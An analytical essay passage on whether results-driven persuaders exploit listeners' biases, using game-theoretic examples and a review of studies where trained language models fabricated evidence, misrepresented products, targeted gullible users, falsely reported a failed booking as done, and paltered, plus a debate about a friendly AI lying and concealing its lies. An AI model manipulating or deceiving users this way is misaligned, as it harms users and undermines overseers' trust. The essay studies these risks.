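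In Suzy's case, an honest meeting is worth 40 and the trick adds 15. With a δ of 0.9, she can accept a detection risk of only 15/360, or about 4%. But a customer who has just bought solar panels won't need more for decades, so her δ for Bob is close to 0, and she has to worry about whom he tells. If four neighbouring shopkeepers would each refuse a meeting worth 40 after hearing Bob's story, she has 160 to lose, and the trick is worthwhile if the risk is below about 9%.

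The rule assumes that Bob never forgives. If he stays away for only three meetings, a persuader with *g* and *v* of 1 and a δ of 0.9 loses 2.44 instead of 9 when caught, and can accept a detection risk of up to 41%. The rule also assumes that Bob never suspects an honest persuader. Mistaken suspicion weakens the persuader's reason to be honest, because being fair no longer guarantees future meetings. If Bob wrongly drops an honest persuader 5% of the time, the limit rises from 11% to 21%.

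Memory also doesn't give a persuader a reason to be fair every time. With a δ of 0.9, a *v* of 1 and a 50% chance of detection, it will pass up any extra gain below 4.5 and take any larger one. Crawford mentions a 1985 analysis by Joel Sobel in which an enemy builds up a reputation as a friend and eventually exploits it. A long record of fair dealing over small sums is therefore weak evidence of what such an agent will do when the sum is large or when it knows the meeting is the last.

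Reputation can even support a slanted policy. Arieli and Stewart cite work in which a persuader who has only cheap talk can, under some conditions, do about as well as one who can commit to a policy, because it has a reputation to maintain. Doing as well as the prosecutor would mean winning convictions of 60% of defendants when 30% are guilty. To keep its reputation, the persuader only has to be as reliable as its listeners have come to expect, which may not be very reliable.

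The hardest quantity to estimate is *d*, and it is probably smallest for the messages that exploit biases most directly. If Suzy says the panels will pay for themselves in eight years and they take thirty, Bob will eventually find out from his electricity bills, but if she mentions a warehouse, he may never suspect that it affected him. Similarly, only the aggressive version of Luguri and Strahilevitz's sign-up screens angered people. The risk that listeners will remember therefore deters lies and crude pressure much more than a well-chosen anchor.

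### A penalty from outside

A regulator can impose costs on a company whether or not its customers remember or come back. In September 2025, on the second day of a jury trial, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle allegations by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) about Prime, its paid membership. According to the law firm Alston & Bird (2025), the FTC alleged that Amazon used dark patterns to enrol people and deliberately made it complicated to cancel. Amazon agreed to a civil penalty of $1 billion, up to $1.5 billion for customers, and extensive requirements for its future conduct. It admitted no wrongdoing. *Amazon to pay $2.5 billion, one of the largest FTC settlements* (Smith, 2025) quotes its statement that the company and its executives have always followed the law.

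Inside Retail's *Amazon fined $2.5 billion for duping Prime members* points out that Amazon makes $2.5 billion in sales about every 33 hours, and that its shares hardly moved. Neither fact shows that the alleged practices were profitable, because sales aren't profits and investors may have expected a settlement.

A better comparison is with what each affected customer was worth. About 35 million customers were eligible for payment, so the settlement comes to roughly $71 for each of them. In the detection rule, a penalty *F* adds to the future dealings the persuader could lose:

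g > d × [F + vδ/(1 − δ)].

If a firm expected a one in four chance of paying $71 per customer, its expected penalty would be about $18 per customer. Future dealings aside, a design that earned more than that from each extra sign-up would still be worth using. To deter the firm, the regulator would have to catch such designs more often or impose larger penalties. The eligible customers signed up over six years, and the delay would make the penalty matter even less to an agent that gives the distant future little weight.

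### Why rivals don't warn the customer

Competition may not protect customers where memory and regulators don't. If Suzy hides a bad deal in the small print, a rival could win her customers by telling them about it, but *Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2006) shows why the rival might prefer to keep quiet.

Suppose the $15-a-month maintenance plan with the pre-ticked box brings in $3,600 per customer over twenty years and costs the firm $600 to provide, a profit of $3,000. Half the customers don't notice the box. The other half untick it and pay a local cleaner $600 for the same work, so the firm's profit from the plan averages $1,500 per customer. If the panels cost $30,000 to install, competition pushes their price down to $28,500. Customers who don't notice the box pay $32,100 in total, including the plan, and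 those who untick it pay $29,100, including the cleaner.

Now suppose an honest rival charges $30,000 for panels and $600 for maintenance, and advertises the truth about Suzy's ticked box. A customer who understands the warning can pay the rival $30,600, or go to Suzy, untick the box and pay $29,100, so the rival has taught him how to get a better deal from Suzy. Customers who miss the warning also go to her, because $28,500 looks cheaper than $30,000. Suzy's firm has no reason to educate customers either, since each one who learns about the box turns from a profit of $1,500 into a loss of $1,500.

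Gabaix and Laibson call this the "curse of debiasing". It depends on the customer having an easy alternative to the expensive extra. If finding a cleaner took $2,000 worth of trouble, an informed customer would spend $31,100 by going to Suzy, so the rival's offer of $30,600 would win. It also depends on some customers being naive. Bayesian customers would assume a price they couldn't see was high, so the firm would gain nothing by hiding it.

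Firms in this market can hardly afford not to exploit the bias, because without the income from ticked boxes they can't match their competitors' prices. But they don't get rich from it, because competition forces them to pass the gains on to customers who notice the box and get their panels below cost. So a listener's bias can be worth a lot even when the persuader keeps almost none of that value, and a persuader who cares only about results still has to exploit it to stay in business.

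### Agents that others can read

Listeners can remember exploitation, and fines can punish it, only after it has happened. Bob would be much safer if he could tell, before Suzy spoke, whether she was the sort of person who would trick him.

The philosopher David Gauthier made this possibility central to his 1986 book *Morals by Agreement*. He distinguished two dispositions that a self-interested agent might have. A *straightforward maximiser* takes whichever action serves it best each time it chooses. A *constrained maximiser* keeps to mutually beneficial arrangements with people it expects to do the same, even when breaking them would serve it better, but not with people it expects to cheat. Gauthier argued that a rational agent would choose to be a constrained maximiser, because others will let it into arrangements from which they exclude straightforward maximisers. He assumed only that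 people are "translucent", meaning that others can judge their dispositions imperfectly but better than by guesswork.

How much better depends on the stakes. Suppose Bob judges sellers correctly with probability *p*, whether they are fair or not, and meets only those he judges to be fair. If Suzy is reliably fair, she gets a meeting worth 40 with probability *p*. If she is disposed to use the trick, she gets a meeting worth 55 whenever he misjudges her, which has probability 1 − p. Fairness pays if

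40p > 55(1 − p),

which means that Bob has to be right more than 58% of the time. If the trick doubled the value of the meeting, he would have to be right more than two-thirds of the time. Gauthier's own argument is more demanding, because in his cases both sides can cheat, so a constrained maximiser also has to avoid the people who would take advantage of it.

The cheap-talk example shows how much such a disposition could help. Suzy lost 408 when Bob could believe only "small" or "large", and would have lost 100 if he had known that she would give him the exact figure. If Bob could read her disposition, he could know that, and she could avoid the extra loss. But once he believed her exact figures, she could cut her loss almost to nothing by inflating them, and it isn't obvious why a purely instrumental agent wouldn't do so.

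### Paying the driver

Derek Parfit described a purer version of this problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A man's car breaks down in the desert at night. He has no money with him, but the only other driver in the area will take him home if he promises to pay a reward on arrival. The man knows that once he is home, paying will only make him worse off, so he can't sincerely promise to pay. He also can't lie convincingly, so the driver leaves him there.

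If the hitchhiker values his life at $1,000,000 and the reward is $1,000, an agent that would pay ends up with $999,000, while one that wouldn't is still in the desert. Everyone agrees that it is better to be the sort of person who pays, but they disagree about what it is rational to do once he is home.

*Causal decision theory* ranks actions by what they cause. The man is already home, and paying can't cause a rescue that has already happened, so he should keep the money. *Evidential decision theory* ranks actions by how good the outcome is likely to be given that he takes them. He already knows he is safe, so paying would give him no further evidence that he was rescued, and this theory usually agrees that he should keep the money. *Functional decision theory*, which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed in 2017, has him ask which answer his way of deciding should give, given everywhere that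 answer is relied on, including by the driver in the desert. He should pay, because if the answer is "pay", he gets home and pays $1,000, and if it is "keep the money", he never gets home.

Defenders of causal decision theory reply that once the man reaches his front door, his rescue no longer depends on whether he pays. They can accept that he would have done well to make himself into someone who pays. Parfit thought it could be rational to make oneself disposed to act irrationally, but that the act would still be irrational. Gauthier disagreed, holding that if it is rational to adopt a disposition, it is rational to act on it. The dispute is about whether a theory of rational choice should assess single acts, given everything the agent now knows, or the policy that led to them. People who would pay are more likely to get home, which favours assessing the policy, but this doesn't settle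 the dispute because a defender of assessing single acts can say that the driver was rewarding irrationality.

Suppose Bob has judged Suzy to be fair and sat down to listen. If she reasons causally, she will exploit his biases as long as doing so won't lose her later meetings. If Bob can read her, he will foresee this and refuse to meet her in the first place. If she reasons by policy instead, she will treat him fairly, and he will agree to meet her.

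A causal reasoner who sees the problem coming can also change the situation in advance. Suzy could let Bob's accountant sit in, or sign a contract that lets him return the panels within a year. Using the trick would then have a downside for her at the moment she was tempted, and under both theories she should be fair. The man in the desert would gladly have signed a binding contract if he had had one with him.

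### When listeners can't tell

Every version of this argument works only if the listener's judgement depends on what the persuader is actually disposed to do. If Bob can judge Suzy no better than a coin toss would, her expected payoff is 20 if she is fair and 27.5 if she is exploitative. Functional decision theory doesn't help Bob here. Similarly, if the driver picked people up at random, the driver's choice wouldn't depend on how the man decides, and the theory would recommend that he keep the money.

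A persuader also has a reason to hide whether it is fair. Suzy gets the meeting because Bob believes she is fair, and looking fair may require her to give up less than being fair. If exploitative sellers learn to copy the manner of fair ones, Bob's accuracy in telling them apart falls towards 50%, and below 58% Suzy no longer gains by being fair. People's failure to notice false claims in the chatbot conversations isn't encouraging, but those were short typed exchanges with strangers, and people may judge a colleague of ten years much better. Institutions can also make persuaders easier to judge, as when the law required the prosecutor to report every result.

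Good judgement protects only the people who have it. If Suzy can tell which customers would see through her, her best disposition is to treat them fairly and use the trick on the rest. A perceptive Bob might read that disposition correctly and still be glad to deal with her, because he would know she would treat him fairly.

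## What persuaders selected only for results do

If Suzy's employer kept the sales lines that won customers and dropped the rest, its sales talk would come to exploit biases wherever that worked, even if nobody at the firm intended it. Developers can select a language model's messages in the same way. The model produces many messages, each is scored by its results, and training makes the high-scoring kinds more likely. If the score counts only sales or changed minds, and the argument for exploitation is right, the model will drift towards slanting, tricks or lies wherever they raise the score.

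Such training fits the first two steps of the argument well, because it favours the messages with the best results and gives fairness no value. The resulting model fits them less well, because it need not calculate expected utility or have a sale as its goal. It has habits that come from the human writing it first learned from, earlier training to be honest and harmless, and whatever earned a high score. If its customers changed, the model would probably carry on as before, whereas a purely instrumental agent would switch to what worked on the new ones. Training also reinforces only messages that the model produces, so it may never find the best one.

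These experiments also usually stop scoring the persuader when the conversation ends, so it faces no penalty if a customer later complains, warns a neighbour or calls a regulator. Exploitation should be most attractive under these conditions.

### Competing for simulated customers

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for products, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news stories. In the sales task, the model wrote two pitches for each of 1,024 products. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, then played 20 customers with different biographies and chose between the pitches.

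El and Zou used two training methods. In the simpler one, they trained the model on the pitch most customers preferred, along with the reasoning that led to it, and discarded the other pitch. In the second, *text feedback*, the model also learned to predict what the customers thought of both pitches. The table gives the results of text feedback on new products, candidates and stories. The lead is how far the trained model's win rate against the untrained one exceeded 50%. False content means misrepresentation in the sales task and unsupported figures in the other two tasks, as judged by GPT-4o.

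| Task | Model | Lead (points) | False content before training | False content after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

One trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. Another changed the death toll in a report of a bombing from at least 78 to 80. Populist language in campaign statements also became more common, from 27% to 30% for Qwen and from 23% to 25% for Llama.

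In the training run that produced a 6.3-point lead in sales, misrepresentation rose by 5.7%, from 2.28% of pitches to 2.41%. The paper's abstract overstates this increase by pairing the 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, which comes from a different run.

Misrepresentation also can't explain most of Llama's success in sales. Even if every misleading pitch won a customer it would otherwise have lost, 2.6% of pitches could account for at most 2.6 of the 5.9 points. The rest may have come from livelier writing or from slanting that GPT-4o didn't count as misrepresentation. Qwen's misleading pitches became about 40% more common, yet it gained almost no lead. In sales, then, the extra misrepresentation looks more like a by-product of training than the reason training worked.

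El and Zou instructed the models to stay true to the product description, the candidate's biography or the facts of the story, but false content still rose in most runs. The untrained models had the same instruction, so the comparison doesn't show how much larger the rise would have been without it.

### A juror who is hard to convince

False claims are easier to count in a trial with a fixed list of evidence. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) had small models play the prosecutor in games adapted from trials at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. A larger model played a juror and reported its probability of convicting after each of three exchanges. The prosecutor's reward was the total increase in that probability, plus a small bonus for correct formatting.

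The models playing the prosecutor could make things up, whereas Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor had to report his findings truthfully. Facing a juror who started at a probability of 10%, the models invented about one claim per game before training and more than six after 100 training steps. The smallest model raised the juror's probability by an average of 49 percentage points before training and 86 after those 100 steps. The models also came to press the juror more openly to change its mind. They kept inventing claims in two settings where they had not trained, selling houses and giving nutrition advice.

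After training against a juror who started at 50%, the smallest model invented evidence in 73% of games. Against the juror who started at 10%, it did so in nearly all of them. The conservative judge got better evidence because she was slow to change her mind, but her prosecutor couldn't lie. Here the model could lie, and the more resistant juror heard more fabrications.

Wei and colleagues also examined which strategies were associated with success in 8,800 conversations, controlling for differences between cases, models and instructions. Misrepresentation, pressure and false information had some of the strongest associations with the juror's final belief. Logical appeals were also associated with success, as was anchoring, which the study's list of strategies counts as acceptable even though it is one of the biases in Suzy's sales talk. A study using this list could therefore report a decline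 in misconduct while a model exploited more biases. The associations don't prove that any strategy caused the juror to convict.

The models trained in this study are far smaller than those companies now sell. But according to the paper, a much stronger model, Claude Opus 5, used misaligned strategies to get better prices from suppliers in a simulated business.

The best remedies that Wei and colleagues tried combined guidance on acceptable strategies with a penalty for unacceptable ones. Some versions also included a few clean examples to learn from. The penalty makes honesty count towards the score, so a model trained with it is no longer selected only for how much it sways the juror.

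### Singling out the users who fall for it

Williams, Carroll and colleagues found in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) that training can teach a model to trick only the listeners who will fall for it, without anyone planning this. They trained Llama-3-8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In the therapy conversations, users described an urge to take drugs, steal or hurt someone, and some of them rewarded the model for encouraging it. When only 2% of users did so, the model learned to encourage those users but still gave the others sensible advice.

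The model could identify the 2% from hints about their character, such as signs that they were gullible. It also targeted them when the hints didn't concern gullibility, so it needed only a cue that correlated with the ratings. This model scored about the same as the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, presumably because the tests didn't contain the cues.

In another setting, a booking failed with an error message the user couldn't see, and the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through. Williams and colleagues then had a second model remove harmful conversations from the training data. The lying stopped, but the trained model began to talk users out of their trips instead, for instance by raising doubts about the weather. Even when safety examples made up as much as three-quarters of the training data, they did little to reduce the harm in the therapy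 conversations.

These results depend on simulated users designed to reward bad behaviour, and the researchers call their set-up for advice on risky choices unrealistic. The study therefore can't show how many real people would reward a chatbot for encouraging their worst impulses. It does show that a small minority of such users may be enough to produce this behaviour, and that an average over all users can hide what happens to that minority.

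Later work supports the general finding but makes it harder to apply from one setting to another. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) evaluated frontier models in several environments and found no stable tendency to manipulate. Whether models misrepresented future actions depended mainly on the rewards and on how permissive the user was, while whether they distorted facts depended most on how difficult that was. A model's behavior in therapy conversations may therefore reveal little about how it would sell solar panels.

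### Knowing the answer and saying something else

A model that makes more false claims might have come to believe them. Liang and colleagues tested this with their index of indifference to truth. They asked the model a multiple-choice question, took the probability it gave each answer as its belief, and compared this belief with what the model told a customer.

The customers were shopping for products with a particular feature. In each of 1,200 scenarios, the researchers varied whether the model's information showed that the cheapest product had the feature, showed that it lacked the feature, or left the question open. They compared Llama-3-8B before and after training that rewards answers people rate highly.

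| What the model knew about the feature | Claimed it was there, before training | Claimed it was there, after training |
|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The trained model behaves much like the speaker who says yes to every question because customers buy when they hear yes. Its beliefs remained fairly accurate, but its claims followed them much less closely. The index rose by 0.285 on its scale from 0 to 1. After training, more than 80% of the model's answers earned the top rating.

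Training also increased *paltering*, the use of true statements to mislead, by 58%. Paltering is the paper's closest category to slanted evidence. Liang and colleagues estimated how much each kind of misleading talk reduced the value customers got from their choices. The loss linked to paltering rose from 0.49 to 0.89 units, while the loss linked to unverified claims stayed between 0.5 and 0.6. So after training, the statements that harmed customers most were true, and a rule against false assertions would permit them.

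These categories are hard to apply, though. Human raters agreed only slightly more than chance about which answers belonged in them, and the researchers relied on a language model whose labels matched the majority of raters 70% to 90% of the time. In a broader set of 2,400 scenarios, training increased each kind of misleading talk by only 8% to 10%.

Wei and colleagues' prosecutors, by contrast, partly lost track of the evidence. When the researchers asked whether invented claims were true, later versions of the model accepted more of them than earlier versions did, although the inventions had become more obvious. The models also made more mistakes when the question came in the middle of a trial. Some of the fabrication was therefore error rather than deceit. Training the models to recognise fabrications didn't reliably make them more honest. These prosecutors are poor examples of a purely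 instrumental agent in this respect, because such an agent would want to know which of its claims were false, if only to avoid getting caught.

### A laboratory's test on real people

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), Google DeepMind tested its Gemini 3 Pro model in a study of 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India, who made decisions about public policy, finance or health. The researchers gave the model a hidden goal in every conversation. In some conversations, they told it to use manipulative techniques, which they defined to include exploiting biases. In others, they told it not to deceive people or invent information. A control group read information cards instead.

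The model used manipulative techniques when told to, and its conversations changed what people believed and did. But using the techniques more often didn't consistently make it more successful, and the results varied by subject and country. This counts against a general version of step 3, because if exploiting biases were always the better method, doing more of it should usually have worked better.

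The experiment doesn't settle how the techniques compare with fair presentation, because the model argued for one side in both versions and even the control group's cards favoured one option. Akbulut and colleagues also tested how the model responded to instructions, without training it further on its success with participants. Their study therefore shows what the techniques achieved, but not what selection for results would have produced.

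### Keeping a crowd uninformed

A persuader can also affect people who never hear from it, if they copy those who do. In *Steering the Herd* (Arghal, He and colleagues, 2025), simulated customers decide one after another whether to buy a car. Each sees what earlier customers did and gets a private signal about whether the car is good. A planner chooses how accurate each signal is, but it can't lie or choose what the signal says. The customers know how accurate the signals are.

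Suppose customers think the car is 70% likely to be good, and signals are normally 75% accurate. A customer who gets a bad signal multiplies odds of 7 to 3 by 25/75 and arrives at 7 to 9, or about 44%, so she doesn't buy. If the planner lowers the accuracy to 69%, the same signal leaves her at about 51%, and she buys. She would have bought after a good signal too, so the next customer learns nothing from her purchase and is in the same position. A planner that wants only sales can therefore sell more by making signals slightly less accurate, even when every customer is perfectly Bayesian.

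Arghal and colleagues used a language model as the planner, and its choices broadly followed the strategy they had calculated to be best. When the planner's goal was sales and the car was bad, customers' welfare fell by 40% to 50%. A planner whose goal was customers' welfare raised it. The researchers gave the model its goal in a prompt and tested no human customers, so the result is evidence that a model can find such a strategy, but not that training would lead it to one.

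The simulated customers also overreacted to signals that contradicted what they already believed. The planner kept paying for accurate signals when most customers thought the car was bad, which Arghal and colleagues interpret as taking advantage of that overreaction. If they are right, the planner profited from the customers' bias, in this case by providing better information.

### Learned, copied or produced by the audience

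The trained models may have exploited their listeners because doing so improved their results. They may instead have copied how people sell things, or responded to peculiarities of simulated audiences.

Copying human writing surely explains part of it. More than a quarter of Qwen's campaign statements used populist language before El and Zou trained it. Liang and colleagues found that models became more misleading without further training when asked to serve a company's interests alongside the user's. Unverified claims rose by about 26% in both GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But copying doesn't explain why Williams and colleagues' model encouraged only the users who would reward it. More plausibly, models learn a range of sales techniques from human writing, and training then reinforces the ones that score well.

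A bigger problem for El and Zou's results is that some of the misconduct depended on the simulated audience. When they described the audience only by age, sex, education, income and whether people lived in a city, the trained models still won. Misrepresentation and populism rose again, but unsupported figures in campaign statements did not change on average, and posts encouraging unsafe behaviour became about 6% less common.

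In 925 choices between product descriptions, real people picked the trained Llama's version 56.2% of the time, about as often as the simulated customers had. El and Zou didn't test whether the descriptions people preferred were the misleading ones. They suggest that real users, who can draw on outside knowledge, might punish fabrications. This seems plausible for a claim about a watch case, which the buyer will eventually hold, but less so for political claims, since people in the chatbot experiments hardly noticed which ones were false.

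Training most clearly improved accuracy in Llama's social media posts, which became more popular while the share with unsupported figures fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. Qwen's share rose from 1.7% to 4.8% on the same task, bringing the two models closer together. With only two models, this may be a coincidence, but it would be expected if the audience liked a certain number of striking figures and didn't care where they came from. Training would then have moved both models toward that number, making Qwen less accurate and Llama more accurate.

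## Persuaders who may be mistaken or who mean well

Some of the trained prosecutors came to accept evidence they had made up. A persuader that has the facts wrong may also be wrong about what it should want the listener to do. One person who answered the 2010 question argued that people are very bad at judging when they are wrong, so they shouldn't mislead anyone while they are seriously unsure of their own position. A purely instrumental agent has the same reason to be honest if its mistakes would set back its goals and the listener could have caught them.

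### A listener who can stop a bad plan

Suppose Suzy wants to put a demonstration system on Bob's roof at her own expense, and needs his permission. A good plan will bring her customers worth 10, and a bad one will lose her 30. Bob knows his shoppers, his landlord and his roof, so he may see problems she has missed. After a fair presentation, he agrees to 70% of good plans and 40% of bad ones. If she exploits his biases, he agrees to 95% of both.

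Let *p* be the probability that the plan is good. Then

EU(fair) = 0.7 × 10p − 0.4 × 30(1 − p) = 19p − 12

EU(exploit) = 0.95 × [10p − 30(1 − p)] = 38p − 28.5.

| Suzy's confidence in the plan | Fair presentation | Exploiting Bob's biases |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.3 | −1.9 |
| 80% | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| 87% | 4.5 | 4.6 |
| 95% | 6.05 | 7.6 |
| 100% | 7.0 | 9.5 |

The two are equal when *p* is 16.5/19, or about 87%. Compared with a fair presentation, the trick gets Bob to accept 25 more of every 100 good plans, but also 55 more of every 100 bad ones, and each bad plan loses three times what a good one gains. Suzy therefore gains by exploiting him only if the odds that her plan is good are better than 6.6 to 1.

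This result depends on Bob's judgement. If he agreed to 70% of plans regardless of quality, exploiting him would be better whenever the plan was worth proposing. It also depends on Suzy bearing the loss. If she earned a commission of 10 on every agreement, she would average 9.5 with the trick and at most 7 with a fair presentation, however bad the plans were.

Suzy also learns from asking Bob fairly. If she starts at 80% and he refuses, her confidence should fall to 67%, and she does better to drop the plan. If she starts at 95%, his refusal lowers her confidence only to 90%, and she still wants him to agree. If the trick works as well on someone who has just refused, asking fairly first and using the trick only if Bob says no is worth 7.9, compared with 7.6 for using it straight away. A confident agent like Suzy would therefore be honest with everyone who agreed with it, and would drop a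 plan after a refusal only if the refusal made it doubt the plan enough.

Suzy also has to allow for overconfidence. If the plans she feels 95% sure of turn out well only 80% of the time, she will use the trick expecting 7.6 but get 1.9 on average, when being fair would have brought her 3.2. If she thinks it equally likely that such plans succeed 95% or 80% of the time, she should put their chance of success at 87.5%, which leaves her almost nothing to gain by exploiting him. But fallibility gives an agent less reason to be fair when its judgement is more reliable. An agent that is justifiably 99% confident can expect 9.1 from the trick and 6.8 from being fair.

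### Methods that favour the true side

A fair hearing helps good plans more than bad ones, while exploiting a bias helps both equally. The writer Scott Alexander drew a similar distinction in his essay *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons*. According to LessWrong's *Asymmetric Weapons*, he called logical debate an "asymmetric weapon" because, unlike rhetoric or violence, it is stronger in the hands of the side that is right. A commenter from the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills, applied the idea to personal habits. He wrote that a rationality technique helps you get more done when getting more done is a good idea, whereas a productivity trick helps regardless.

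Bob's agreement after a fair presentation has a Bayes factor of 70/40, or 1.75, in favour of the plan. His agreement after the trick has a factor of 95/95, or 1, so it is no evidence that the plan is good.

Alexander claimed this advantage for debate only in ideal conditions, which he said might never occur in real life. The chatbot conversations were far from ideal, since listeners hardly noticed which claims were false. If Bob were nearly as poor a judge as those listeners, and accepted 60% of bad plans after a fair hearing instead of 40%, Suzy would do better to exploit him whenever she was at least about 81% confident.

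In a follow-up whose text appears on Play Podcasts, Alexander raised a worse possibility, that on some issues rational debate favours the wrong side. He was thinking of *The Secret of Our Success*, a book on cultural evolution that describes people following useful customs they can't justify. If Bob found his bad objections easier to put into words than his sound ones, a careful discussion might make his decision worse.

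A persuader that is confident of its view, and so doesn't fear being mistaken, has a different reason to inform. Kartik, Lee and Suen show in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* that when two people start with different priors, each expects better evidence to move the other closer to their own view. Suppose Suzy thinks a plan is 80% likely to be good, Bob thinks 40%, and a test gives the right answer 80% of the time. A favourable result would raise Bob's belief to 73%, and an unfavourable one would lower it to 14%. Suzy thinks a favourable result is 68% likely, so she expects Bob's belief to average 54% after the test. She would expect it to average 80% after a perfect test. Bob expects the first test to lower Suzy's belief from 80% to about 69% on average.

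Suzy may therefore prefer better evidence even if she cares only about what Bob believes, though a trick that would raise his belief to 90% might still be more attractive. If she privately thought the plan was bad, she would expect the test to count against her, so persuaders who don't believe their own case have the most to gain by withholding evidence.

### Coming to believe the side one argues

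Persuading others can make the persuader overconfident. In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021) tested this at four international debating competitions, where organisers assign speakers to a side at random. The 473 debaters had 15 minutes to prepare. They answered questions just before they spoke and again after an hour of debate, and could win money for accurate answers. For example, when the motion regretted the European Union's freedom of movement, debaters estimated how likely it was that more than 35% of British respondents to a 2018 survey saw more disadvantages than advantages in the Schengen Area.

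Before the debate began, speakers for the motion were already about 7 percentage points more likely than speakers against it to believe facts that favoured the motion. They were also about 6 points more confident that their side would win most of the other debates on the same motion, so confidence in their own skill doesn't explain the difference. After the debate, the gap was about 5 points on the facts and 8 points on the chance of winning. Speakers had learned new arguments for the opposing side, but this didn't clearly bring the two sides' beliefs closer. Much of the effect on factual beliefs lasted until the end of the tournament's qualifying rounds.

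The gap on the facts was less than half as large among more experienced debaters, but they were just as overconfident about their side's chances. Raising the prize for accuracy from €5 to €50 made no clear difference. The judges, who had no side to argue, gave more accurate answers. Schwardmann and colleagues calculated that self-persuasion reduced a debater's expected winnings by about €2 when the prize was €50.

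The effect was about a fifth as large as the average in comparable laboratory studies, which may have used more divisive topics or suffered from selective publication. A 7-point gap between the two sides means each side moved about 3.5 points on average. If Suzy started at 84% and preparing her case moved her that much, she would cross the 87% line and exploit Bob when she shouldn't, but she would lose only about 0.5 by doing so. A shift of that size matters mainly to a persuader who is already close to the line.

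An ideally rational agent would not be exposed to this if it were Bayesian. A Bayesian can't expect new information to move its belief in any particular direction, and a randomly assigned side carries no information about a survey in Britain. Bayesian debaters assigned to opposite sides would therefore have the same beliefs on average. Schwardmann and colleagues found that part of the gap between the two sides arose because debaters put more effort into arguments for their own side and failed to allow for it. Bob made the same mistake when he treated two thriving shops as a random sample of Suzy's customers, except that the debaters had selected the evidence themselves.

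An ideal agent with limited time could still lose knowledge if it looks only for arguments it can use. Even if it correctly allows for the one-sided search, it may never find out what it would have learned from opposing arguments. The essayist Paul Graham (2009) has a related worry about his own work. In *Persuade xor Discover*, he says that writing to persuade involves ingratiating oneself with readers, which could keep a writer away from ideas that are hard to make persuasive.

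Self-persuasion may also help people persuade others. In the competitions, debaters whose beliefs happened to fit their assigned side got higher scores. In a laboratory experiment described in *persuasion and self persuasion* (2020), people took an intellectual test. Those who learned that they could earn money by persuading others that they had done well became more confident in their performance, and greater confidence made people more persuasive, partly through non-verbal signals.

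A person who can't fake confidence may therefore benefit from being overconfident. An agent that can write a confident message whatever it believes doesn't need to deceive itself. But if listeners could read its beliefs, as the driver could read the hitchhiker in the desert, it would have to choose between persuading well and deciding well.

### The friendly AI and the kitten

The user who started the 2010 discussion also asked whether a *friendly* AI would use the dark arts. The replier who had described words as symbols for manipulating the environment thought it almost certainly would, though this might depend on whom it was friendly to and what that person preferred. Being friendly changes the agent's goals but not necessarily its attitude to honesty. An AI that wants Bob to be better off, and doesn't value truthfulness for its own sake, still sends whichever message it expects to help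 him most. Unlike Suzy on commission, it counts Bob's losses as its own, so the 87% calculation applies to it even when only Bob would suffer from a bad plan.

Another participant offered a test case in which a man wants to kill a kitten and an AI wants to save it, because people would want kittens saved if they were wiser and better informed. The AI threatens the man with 50 years of torture unless he lets the kitten go. The threat seems acceptable for two reasons: the man will give in, so the AI won't have to torture him, and the AI is lying anyway. The participant wrote that the threat is apparently right by expected utility, but asked whether we want an AI to act this way.

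A perfectly rational man would also give in to a threat he believed, so the scenario doesn't involve exploiting a bias. But it isn't clear that he should believe this threat. If saving the kitten is worth 10 and 50 years of torture is a loss of 1,000,000, a sincere threat is worthwhile only if the chance of his refusing is below 1 in 100,000. An AI with humane values would therefore only bluff. A man who knew its values could work that out, so the bluff succeeds only if he thinks the AI is cruel.

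Several people in the discussion objected that the AI must have better options, such as rewarding the man or convincing him that killing kittens is wrong. If a reward works 80% of the time and the threat 99%, the threat's advantage is 19% of the kitten's value, or 1.9. An AI that put even a modest value on not terrifying people would offer the reward. Someone else pointed out that the lie maximizes expected utility only under a particular utility function. People who dislike the result can conclude that the function left out something they care about.

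The participant replied that the torture was a distraction. However one weighs the good things, lying to people will sometimes make them better off. People distrust anyone who has lied to them, even for their own good, so the AI would also have a strong reason to hide its lies. Another participant found this less troubling. An AI that understood people would know that they hate being manipulated and would manipulate them only when that was best for them, so they needn't worry.

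That reassurance works only for someone who already knows that the AI is friendly. An unfriendly AI would also claim to be acting for people's good, and would hide its lies. If a friendly AI did the same, people would lose one of the few ways to tell the two apart.

### Matching a persuader's eloquence

In *Informers and Persuaders*, Yudkowsky imagines a world where some authors try to persuade readers of a particular theory and others, the informers, only want to share valuable information. Informers in such a world have reason to show that they are informers. A commenter gave the example of academics who keep using an ugly default typeface because it marks them as serious.

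But if readers have already heard an eloquent persuader, a plain account of the evidence may leave them with the wrong view. Yudkowsky allowed that an informer could deliberately reply with eloquence, provided it was "just exactly as elegant as the previous Persuader, no more, no less". He called this a "wonderful excuse" and regretted that it exists. One respondent to the 2010 question found the limit completely arbitrary, as though the universe had decreed that the best way to inform people must also be fair.

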